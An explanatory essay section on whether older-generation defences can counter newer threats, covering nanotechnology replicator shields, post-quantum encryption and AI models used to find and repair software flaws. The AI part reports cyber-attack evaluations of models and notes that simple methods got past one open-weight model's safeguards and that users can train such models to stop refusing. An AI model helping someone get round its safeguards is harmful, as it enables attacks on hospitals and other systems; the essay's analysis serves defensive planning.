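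The more fundamental problem for the N−1 argument is that the shield may require the same generation of technology as the weapon. Freitas, for example, proposes catching airborne replicators by dropping tiny robots that unfold nets with holes less than half a micrometre wide and fibres about a nanometre thick. Placing 88 kilograms of robots at each of a million sites, roughly one for every town, could allow the nets to sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. The robots would be safer than the replicators because they would not replicate, but only a molecular factory could make them. Freitas says that defences against four such scenarios are easy to imagine with nanotechnology of "comparable sophistication", which a defender with only generation N−1 would lack.

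Even with the robots ready, a sweep would take 24 hours, while the sky would go dark three and a half hours after detection. Freitas replies that once the sky is dark, extra replicators mostly shade one another, so their growth stops being exponential. They would need another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon, so the nets could catch up. The world could probably survive a few dark days if 88,000 tonnes of robots had already been made and distributed.

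A shield against self-replicating nanomachines has to find and disable physical objects smaller than a cell, and the tools that do this best are other objects of about that size. Some defences don't need the attacker's technology. For example, ordinary computers can encrypt data in ways that experts don't expect quantum computers to break, but encryption only has to keep the data secret.

### Does stopping replicators need less than making them?

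Breaking a complex machine is usually easier than building one. Freitas adds that defenders can stockpile their robots in advance and use them only for fighting, while the attacker's machines must also feed, copy themselves and hide. He calculates the mass of defensive robots needed to stop a population of replicators from growing. It equals the mass of the replicators multiplied by the time a robot takes to find and disable one, divided by the time a replicator takes to copy itself. If finding and disabling one takes 36 seconds and copying takes an hour, the defenders need 1% of the replicators' mass. In the earlier example, that is about 10,000 kilograms at hour 20, but 340,000 kilograms at hour 25.

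The calculation assumes that the robots find their targets quickly, which gets harder as the survivors become rare. It also assumes that the replicators are still multiplying. Freitas warns that an attacker could let the replicators multiply quietly, then have them all stop copying and start destroying. The defenders' only remaining advantage would then be their preparation.

These robots are still generation N. A defender with older tools might burn an outbreak. Diamond burns in air at roughly 600–800°C, so an ordinary incinerator could destroy diamond machines sealed in a laboratory, but sapphire machines would not burn. Outdoors, fire would also kill any living things the replicators had reached. A wind of ten metres a second could carry some replicators 180 kilometres in five hours, and the defender would then have to search and burn up to 100,000 square kilometres. Older tools might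 therefore contain an outbreak discovered while it is small and in one place, but probably not one that an attacker has started in thousands of places at once.

Acting that early leaves little time to check whether the alarm is real. The novelist John Robert Marlow, writing in Nanotechnology Now, considered a strike ordered by a president with launch codes. He argued that waiting for confirmation could be fatal, while a mistaken strike could kill millions. Giving the decision to a computer would save time but expose everyone to the computer's mistakes. If the replicators double every hour, a one-hour check lets their number double, which may be acceptable. Freitas's fastest design copies itself in about 100 seconds, which is too fast for a human to check the alarm in time.

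### Building the shield first

If the defence has to use generation N, a responsible group could try to reach it first and build the shield before anyone else can build the weapon. This is the most demanding form of differential technology development. If a shield takes three years longer to develop than a replicator, the group needs a lead of more than three years over everyone else.

Peterson and colleagues suggest that engineers could start designing and testing a shield on computers before advanced nanotechnology exists, since they will probably be able to simulate it well before they can make it. However, attackers could use that time to prepare too. In Bostrom's own example, plans for dangerous replicators are already on the internet when the first laboratory succeeds, and other laboratories are close behind.

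Bostrom concluded that responsible countries would then have to stop the factory technology from spreading until a shield was in place. They would start with persuasion and regulation, but he thought they should be ready to use force against a country that refused, even if it had attacked nobody. This plan assumes they would know who was close to success and could stop them without starting a larger war. It also gives every country outside the group a reason to develop the technology faster. Bostrom cites an argument that rivals with nanotechnology would have even stronger incentives than nuclear powers to build up their arsenals and strike first. A state that expected a shield to protect its rivals but not itself would have another reason to do so.

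The group also has to deserve its power. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* argues that a single body able to watch and disarm everyone would attract people who want to abuse it. Even honest leaders could be blackmailed or overthrown, and one failure at the top could endanger all of civilization.

### Many shields that watch each other

The institute, which Drexler co-founded, prefers a shield whose parts belong to many independent owners who do not trust one another. Each part would look for replicators and monitor the other parts. If one part attacked people or malfunctioned, the rest would combine against it. Peterson and colleagues add that the designs should be public and that all the owners should switch on their parts at the same time, so that nobody has unchallenged control, even briefly.

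This addresses the problem of trust, but all the owners still need generation N. It also assumes that the honest parts can always overpower the dishonest ones and that no single flaw affects most of them. Public designs would let more people, including attackers, find such a flaw.

The shield would also need extraordinary surveillance. Inspectors can look for nuclear weapons without intruding much on private life because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to handle uranium. But molecular factories might be as common as printers, and telling harmless uses from dangerous ones could mean checking individual molecules. Peterson and colleagues would have machines do the checking and show humans nothing unless they found signs of danger that everyone had agreed on beforehand. The Foresight Institute still thinks people should be aghast at this much surveillance and resist it if they can. It offers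 the design in case the surveillance can't be avoided.

A shield could also attack what it was meant to protect. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, objected that Drexler's shield might turn on the living world, much as an autoimmune disease turns on the body. Building the shield from robots that cannot replicate would limit the damage, since a faulty batch could not grow. If the robots had independent owners, those owners might limit it further by stopping one another's robots, but only if their control software was secure. An attacker who took over most of the shield's computers could use its robots to do harm without building any replicators.

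## Encryption on today's computers against quantum computers

Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, will break most of the public-key encryption in use today. The methods meant to replace it already run on ordinary computers, so this is the clearest case of generation N−1 defending against generation N.

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers first agree on a secret key over a line that anyone may be tapping. They do this with public-key encryption, which uses a public key that everyone can see and a private key that its owner never reveals. They then encrypt the rest of the conversation with the secret key and a different cipher, usually AES. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, also rely on public and private keys. Quantum computers threaten key agreement and signatures. They would help an attacker much less against AES, and a 256-bit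 AES key should be long enough to resist them.

### How a quantum computer would break RSA

RSA, one of the oldest public-key methods, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Its public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. Multiplying primes is easy, but nobody knows how to recover two large ones from N in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. RSA-2048, a common version, uses an N of 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits.

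In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor found a way to factor large numbers on a quantum computer. To factor a number N, his algorithm picks another number g and uses the remainders that g, g², g³ and so on leave when divided by N. The remainders repeat in a cycle, and the length of the cycle usually reveals the factors. If N is 15 and g is 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, then 7 again, so the cycle length is 4. Half that length is 2, and 7² leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of that remainder, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. Larger numbers need one more easy step to extract the factors, and an unlucky choice of g means starting again.

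For RSA-2048 the cycle's length can be a number with hundreds of digits, so no ordinary computer could step through it. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values, so it can calculate the remainders for a vast number of powers at once. Reading the result would normally give just one of them at random, so Shor's algorithm first makes the values interfere, which cancels out most of those that don't fit the cycle. An ordinary computer can then work out the cycle's length from what is left. A similar algorithm breaks elliptic-curve encryption, which has largely replaced RSA for agreeing on keys.

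Longer keys, which protected the file in the password example, would not protect RSA. Gidney (2025) estimates in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* that a quantum computer would need about 6.5 billion of its most demanding basic operations to factor a 2,048-bit number and 270 billion, about 42 times as many, to factor an 8,192-bit one. With standard arithmetic, decrypting a message with the longer key takes its owner about 64 times as much work. The defender's work would grow faster than the attacker's, so the defender needs encryption based on a different mathematical problem.

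### Hiding a secret behind small errors

The main replacement relies on a problem called learning with errors, which the computer scientist Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 17, so that only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts. A woman's secret is the pair (3, 5). She publishes the row (2, 7) and calculates 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7. She then adds a small error of 1 and publishes the result, 8.

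Without the error she would have published 7, and anyone could have written down the equation 2x + 7y = 7. Of the 289 possible secrets, only 17 satisfy it. A second equation would usually leave just one. If her second row is (1, 4), its exact value is 6. Subtracting twice the second equation from the first gives −y = −5, so y is 5 and x is 3.

Suppose instead that her errors are 1 and −1, so she publishes 8 and 5. The same subtraction gives −y = −2, so the attacker concludes that y is 2 and x is 14. The subtraction turns two errors of size 1 into an error of 3 in y, and substituting the wrong y into the second equation produces an error of 11 in x, on a clock with seventeen hours.

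Her secret is still not safe at this size. An attacker who knows that every error is −1, 0 or 1 can test all 289 pairs, and four equations will usually rule out all but the right one. A typical real version has a modulus of 3,329 and a secret of 768 numbers, each with five possible values, which allows about 10⁵³⁷ possible secrets. Solving the equations by subtraction would take hundreds of rounds, and the errors would grow too large to recover the answer long before the end. Better attacks treat the problem as a search for unusually short steps in a grid of points with hundreds of dimensions, called a lattice. The work these attacks require grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and nobody has found a hidden cycle that would let Shor's algorithm do much better.

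Other people can use the published numbers to send messages to the owner of the secret. In the toy version, a sender adds the two rows to get (3, 11) and adds the two published values to get 13. To send a 0, he sends (3, 11) and 13. To send a 1, he adds 8, about half of 17, to the 13 and sends (3, 11) and 4, because 21 leaves a remainder of 4. The owner calculates 3 × 3 + 11 × 5 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 13. If the number she received is close to 13, the message is 0, and if it is about half a clock away, the message is 1. With only two rows, an eavesdropper could guess how the sender combined them, so real systems use many more numbers and the sender adds errors of his own.

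All this takes only additions and multiplications of small numbers, which a laptop can do in well under a millisecond. The defender can also make the attacker's job much harder with little extra work. The standard version comes in three sizes, with public keys ranging from 800 bytes for the smallest to 1,568 for the largest. The designers intended the smallest to be as hard to break as guessing a 128-bit key, and the largest as hard as guessing a 256-bit key, which is about 3 × 10³⁸ times as hard. Unlike longer RSA keys, larger versions of this system therefore restore the advantage that longer passwords gave the old laptop.

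### How big a quantum computer would have to be

No existing quantum computer comes close to breaking RSA-2048. Qubits are so prone to error that a machine has to combine many physical qubits to make each reliable one. The most advanced processors have a few hundred physical qubits, according to *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms that could serve as qubits, but have not yet computed with that many.

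But estimates of what an attacker would need have fallen quickly. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) calculated that factoring a number of that size would take 20 million qubits. Gidney's 2025 paper reduced this to under a million with the same hardware assumptions, mainly by using approximate arithmetic and storing idle qubits more densely. The newest estimate comes from the French company Alice & Bob. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) calculate that 22,593 cat qubits, the company's preferred type, could do it in about three days.

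| Estimate | Type of qubit | Number of qubits | Time to break RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Superconducting | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | Atoms held by lasers | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | Superconducting "cat" qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

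The last two rows assume different machines from the first two, so they don't continue the same trend. Gidney saw no way to cut his figure by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. Cain and colleagues rely on atoms that lasers can move during the calculation, which allows more efficient error correction but makes each step slower. Their machine could break RSA-2048 with only 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, but would probably take years.

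Cat qubits are designed to suffer very few bit flips, one of the two main kinds of quantum error. The figure of 22,593 is based on a qubit going about a hundred years without a bit flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If that time is only about an hour, Pappalardo and colleagues estimate the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Their employer has an interest in making cat qubits look good, and ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer* notes that the work has not yet been peer reviewed.

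A machine with fewer qubits may be harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) discusses a design that could break RSA-2048 in nearly a month with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits, but each qubit would need connections to ten others, including some that are not adjacent to it. For attacking 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, the paper considers half a million qubits in a simple flat grid more feasible. These keys are also likely to be broken before RSA-2048. Half a million qubits might break one in tens of minutes, while Gidney's machine, up to twice as large, would need days to break RSA-2048.

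Nobody can turn such figures into a reliable date. According to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*, Microsoft expects to be able to build a scalable quantum computer by 2029, but physicists have disputed its earlier claims about the same technology. Defenders can't rely on qubit counts to judge how close the danger is, because a better algorithm can reduce the size of the machine an attacker needs.

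### Thirty years' warning

Castle owners had to face cannon before they had a proven defence, but RSA users have had more than thirty years to prepare for quantum computers. They learned of Shor's algorithm in 1994, when no useful quantum computer existed. Sandberg calls the work on quantum-safe encryption a clear example of differential technology development.

In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers everywhere to propose replacements and to attack one another's proposals. NIST's *Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standards* (2024) reports that it received 82 submissions and accepted 69 for the first round. It reduced these to 26, then 15, and finally chose four. Three of the four became official standards on 14 August 2024:

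- ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, which uses a structured form of learning with errors.
- ML-DSA, for digital signatures, which also relies on lattice problems.
- SLH-DSA, for digital signatures, which relies on hash functions, the scrambling functions that computers already use to check whether a file has changed.

The American government has since brought its deadlines forward. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that covers the most important federal systems. Those systems must use the new methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* reports that other federal systems have until 2035. In October, NIST told agencies how to decide which systems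 to move first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). The European Union wants its critical infrastructure to finish switching by the end of 2030, and Britain has set deadlines of 2031 for its highest priorities and 2035 for everything else.

Gidney supports retiring vulnerable systems between 2030 and 2035, although he doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030. He would rather not depend on his opponents making slow progress. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that even 2031 is "way too late".

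Key agreement on the web has changed quickly because a few companies can update the software at both ends of many connections. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic reaching it already used post-quantum key agreement. Most of those users had done nothing except let their browsers update. The figure is a poor guide to adoption in hospitals, factories or banks' internal networks, where no single company can make the change. It also excludes signatures, and public websites still used RSA or elliptic curves to prove their identity at the time.

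### Messages recorded before the change

An attacker can record encrypted messages today and wait for a quantum computer that can decrypt them, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". The recording includes the public numbers that the two computers exchanged to agree on their secret key. A quantum computer could work out the key from those numbers and then decrypt the messages. Upgrading the software later doesn't protect these messages, because the attacker already has a copy with the old encryption.

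The mathematician Michele Mosca suggested adding the number of years that data must stay secret to the number of years it will take to change the encryption. If the total is longer than the time until a large quantum computer exists, some of the data is already at risk. For example, if a hospital upgrades its encryption at the end of 2030 and a capable quantum computer appears in 2035, a message sent in 2028 that must stay secret for five years is safe, but a medical record sent the same day that must stay secret for thirty years will be readable for the last twenty-three of them.

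How much an attacker could read depends on how the computers agreed on their keys. Modern connections usually create a new elliptic-curve key each time, so an attacker has to break each key separately. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that breaking one would take about an hour, so a single machine could break some 8,500 a year. The first owner of such a machine would have to choose targets, and most people's old messages would probably not be worth an hour of machine time. But many websites once used one RSA key for all their visitors' connections, and breaking one of those keys could expose years of recorded traffic.

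Signatures are less urgent because recording them gives an attacker no such advantage. A bank that checks a signature in 2028 can rely on it if nobody can forge one until 2035. This is a good reason for the American order to put key agreement first.

### Equipment that nobody can upgrade

Some devices can't run the new methods. A signature from the middle-sized version of ML-DSA takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The difference hardly affects a browser, but a smart card or an industrial sensor may not have enough memory. A satellite may have enough memory but no safe way to replace its encryption.

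Before installing a software update, many devices check the manufacturer's signature against a public key that was permanently fixed in the chip at the factory. If that is an RSA key, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge the signature and install any program. The manufacturer couldn't fix this with an update, so the owner would have to replace or disconnect the device.

The White House budget office has told agencies to find systems that cannot support the new encryption and to prioritize replacing or retiring them, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*. Replacing equipment takes far more money and time than sending out software, and even software fixes often go uninstalled for a long time.

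### SIKE and the risk of a bad replacement

A replacement can also turn out weaker than the encryption it replaces. In July 2022, NIST kept a key-agreement method called SIKE as one of four candidates for further study. SIKE hid its secret in a complicated path from one elliptic curve to another, an idea cryptographers had studied for about a decade. Within weeks of NIST's decision, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that, on an ordinary computer, broke SIKE's smallest version in 62 minutes and its largest in less than a day.

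SIKE worked only if its users published where their secret path sent certain points on the curve. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to reconstruct the path from this information. The theorem predated SIKE, but few cryptographers knew that branch of mathematics. Earlier the same year, Ward Beullens had shown that a laptop could break the smallest version of Rainbow in a weekend. Rainbow was a signature method and one of NIST's seven finalists. At least two of the 15 third-round candidates were therefore unsafe against existing computers.

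The public competition worked, because researchers broke both methods before NIST adopted either. But it cannot show that the surviving methods are secure, since nobody has proved that learning with errors is hard. Regev proved only that a method for solving typical examples of it would also let a quantum computer solve the hardest examples of some older lattice problems. Those problems might turn out to be easy too, and an attacker might be able to exploit the extra structure that ML-KEM adds to save space. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm that seemed to solve some versions of learning with errors, though not the one in ML-KEM. Other researchers found a fatal mistake in it about a week later.

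RSA has no proof of security either, but it has withstood almost fifty years of attacks by ordinary computers. NIST says it is confident in the new standards after a six-year public evaluation. That is good evidence that they are secure, though SIKE's failure shows that such confidence can disappear suddenly. If someone broke ML-KEM, every system using it would become vulnerable at once, a far worse correlated failure than a fault in one batch of interceptors. The same attack might also break ML-DSA, because both rely on lattices. SLH-DSA would probably remain secure. In 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM.

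Engineers can reduce the risk by combining keys from an old method and a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST permits such hybrids but does not require them, while Pappalardo and colleagues recommend them during the transition. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of a large quantum computer by 2040 and a 5% chance that someone finds a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer by then. If the two are independent, the chance that both happen is 1.5%. A hybrid gives no extra protection against a quantum algorithm that breaks ML-KEM, because a quantum computer able to run it could also break the older method.

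In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid of SIKE and an elliptic curve on some real web connections. Castryck and Decru's attack broke SIKE in 2022, but the elliptic curve still protects any recordings of that traffic, at least until someone builds a large quantum computer.

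## Using AI models to repair software before attackers catch up

Switching to new encryption removes one known weakness from many programs. Most programs also contain flaws that nobody has noticed, and AI models have become good at finding them. A criminal can use such a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and break into its computers, and the company that wrote the software can use the model to find and repair the same flaw. In both cases the AI does what its user asks, so the danger comes from the user, unlike with an AI system that acts against its makers' wishes.

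A few companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable models and control who may use them. Other developers later publish open-weight models of similar ability, which anyone can download and run without supervision. As long as attackers depend on open-weight models, defenders can use better ones, generation N+1 against generation N. The main N−1 claim matters in the reverse case, once attackers have a newer model than defenders do.

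### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner proposed treating the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner was arguing against plans to keep dangerous AI out of malicious hands indefinitely. The first model that can help a novice attack a power grid may be very expensive to train, but the cost of matching it soon falls. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Restrictions on a fixed capability therefore become more intrusive and less effective over time,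 though a short delay can still be worthwhile.

In Toner's account, the buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Frontier developers can lengthen it by keeping new models private for longer, and researchers can do so by testing models for early signs of danger, so that preparations start sooner. Many of those preparations need no AI. Toner suggests teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they are likely to face, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more work of this kind to complement restrictions on what models can do.

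The newer model's great advantage is that its repairs still protect the software after attackers catch up. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the best model can find 80 of them. Defenders use it first and repair all 80. If attackers later get an equally good model that finds the same 80, they will have no unrepaired flaws to exploit. If their model finds flaws independently of the first, they will find about 16 of the remaining 20. Similar models probably miss many of the same flaws. That would be a serious weakness if the two models were layers of one defence, but here it helps the defenders, because the attackers' model will miss many of the remaining flaws.

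Toner doesn't promise the buffer will be long enough. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no time to prepare. A thief could also steal a frontier model, and a state could train its own, so the buffer is most useful against the many attackers who can do neither.

### Why capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of why frontier developers reach dangerous capabilities first and why others follow. The performance of an AI model, p, depends on the money, i, that its developer spends on computing power to train it:

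p = f(i)

The function f improves over time because chips get cheaper and better algorithms need less computation. So each year a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

Training image-recognition software to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021, so the cost halved roughly every six months. Suppose the cost of some dangerous capability starts at $1 billion and falls at the same rate. A developer with $500 million can afford it after six months, and one with $10 million after about 40 months. By then, the leader can spend $1 billion on a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start, and has probably already met several new dangers.

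Attackers with little money don't have to wait 40 months, because they don't have to train their own model. Once a well-funded developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. The length of the buffer therefore depends mostly on how far the leader is ahead of the best-funded developer willing to publish.

Leaders also lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues note that software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters. A ceiling could eventually help software defenders, because if they removed every flaw from a program, even an attacker with a far better model would find nothing to exploit. But programmers keep introducing flaws as they add code.

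### How far behind are open-weight models?

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Researchers gave each model 70 short computer security tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. They also tested both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each model, they looked for an earlier closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

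| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's internal tests | Models released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index of cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

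AISI's headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag is a little too short for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best of its time. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks.

The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 is newer than the models AISI tested and has a longer lag, but Barry used a different measure, so this doesn't show that the gap has started to widen. Four months is a reasonable cautious assumption for the buffer, and seven months is quite possible.

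These comparisons measure average performance, but an attacker may need only one success. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish with open weights. Kimi K3 completed the same attack in one of ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), so by that standard the buffer lasted about three months.

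The best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 succeeded in one out of ten, which is weak evidence of its reliability, since the true rate could be under 1% or over 40%. But even at a 10% success rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, although repeated failures would probably alert a real network's owners.

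Kimi K3 was much further behind on a harder test, in which models had to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. It achieved the most serious kind of attack in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. Attackers may therefore get one dangerous ability within three months of its first appearance but wait much longer for another. Defenders who assume the buffer is the same for every ability could prepare for the wrong one first.

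### Is four months enough?

A repair prevents attacks only if it is in place before attackers can exploit the flaw. The buffer is long enough if:

time to find the flaw + time to write the repair + time to install it < buffer

Suppose the buffer is four months, or about 17 weeks, and defenders use a new model to search the software of a web browser and a hospital scanner. All the times in this table are illustrative.

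| | Web browser | Hospital scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Writing and testing the repair | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Installing it on most machines | 1 week | 104 weeks |
| Total | 7 weeks | 120 weeks |
| Compared with a 17-week buffer | 10 weeks to spare | 103 weeks late |

A browser's maker can send a repair straight to its users, and most will have it within days. The manufacturer of a hospital scanner has to make sure the repair won't harm patients, and every hospital has to find a time to take the machine out of use. In ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell says that older industrial systems may be difficult to patch or unable to support modern security. Many systems in the energy industry were never designed to connect to the internet.

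AI can shorten the first two steps much more easily than the third. Even if a model found the flaw and wrote a perfect repair instantly, the scanner would still be repaired 87 weeks late. Lengthening the buffer from four months to seven would make the repair 90 weeks late instead of 103. The extra three months would help most with ordinary business software, whose owners might take five or six months to find, write and install a repair.

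Because of this delay, unrepaired flaws also accumulate from one model generation to the next. If a better model appears every four months and finds flaws that its predecessor missed, a hospital that takes two years to install repairs will always lack the repairs from the last six generations. A new repair can also make owners who are slow to install it less safe, since attackers can learn from its publication that the old version has a flaw.

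For equipment like this, the hospital needs a defence that doesn't depend on a repair. It could disconnect the scanner from the internet in a day, without knowing what the flaw is. Staff might then have to move images by hand. An intruder already inside the hospital's network might still reach the machine, but far fewer attackers could. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends taking offline any old system that its owners cannot scan, patch or monitor properly. It wants organisations to fix flaws in their other systems within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

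The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, warned finance ministers in August 2026 that faster patching could itself disrupt firms if they cannot test and make changes safely at that pace (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). A bank that installs every update within hours will have fewer known flaws, but a faulty update could stop its payments. The bank can reduce this risk by updating a few machines first and keeping a way to return to the old version. This adds some time to the last step, but much less than waiting for a yearly maintenance period.

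### Giving defenders the model first

A developer can use the buffer deliberately by giving a new model to defenders first. It might start with the people who maintain widely used software, then release a public version with safeguards against its use in attacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe how their employer, Anthropic, did this with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic offered the model to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it generally. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

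About five months later, attackers could download a model with similar abilities, GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same methods failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with the maker of GLM-5.3, so this comparison deserves some caution. But UK AISI and CAISI had found a similar problem with Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. Safeguards also matter less once a model's parameters are public, because users can often train the model to stop refusing.

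Defenders found the 10,000 flaws, but each one remains dangerous until somebody repairs it. If the teams responsible could repair 300 a week, they would need more than 33 weeks to finish, and a 17-week buffer would end when they had repaired about half. They could still prevent most of the harm by starting with the worst flaws and with code that many programs share. Using a better model to find another 10,000 would help little until the teams had more people, or better tools, for writing and checking repairs.

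NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* told organisations to expect a rush of repairs as AI exposed decades of "technical debt", the problems that companies leave in their products and systems to save time or money. The rush seems to have arrived. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a series of announcements in October 2026 of critical flaws in widely used software. He took the strain on the specialists who respond to attacks as a sign that the system was working. He expects the number of reported flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off.

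Lambert's optimism may be justified, but the number of reported flaws is a poor measure of success. It rises both when defenders clear an old backlog and when attackers find flaws first and victims report them. The number of serious flaws still unrepaired when attackers get a comparable model would be a much better measure.

Staged access also favours the defenders the developer chooses. A large software company may get the model months before a small one, or before the volunteers who maintain a program that thousands of companies use. Widening the programme helps more defenders but gives thieves and dishonest insiders more opportunities. Refusals in the public version can also hinder honest users, because a defender looking for a flaw to repair often asks the same questions as an attacker looking for one to exploit.

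### When attackers have the better model

A defender without early access may face attackers who already have a better model. The difference between neighbouring generations can be large. AISI found this with Zero Energy, a simulated network it built with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

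Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. An attacker who obtained such a model could therefore start using it almost at once, so defenders cannot count on much extra time after the buffer ends.

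The test also had important limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was guarding the network or responding to alarms. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small, lacked the latest software updates, and had a configuration mistake that gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that AISI considers the results a minimum, and larger budgets or human help might improve them.

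GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that a defender could not have relied on it to find and close these ways in. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, the newest model can find 80. If an older model can find only 50 of those 80, a defender who repairs all 50 still leaves 30 that an attacker using the newest model can find.

Running the older model many times may close part of this gap. AISI found that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a defender or an attacker could buy 71 of the cheaper runs for the price of one expensive run. If each cheaper run had an independent 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, 71 runs would find it 97% of the time. But if the cheaper model cannot recognise that kind of flaw at all, 71 runs will be no better than one.

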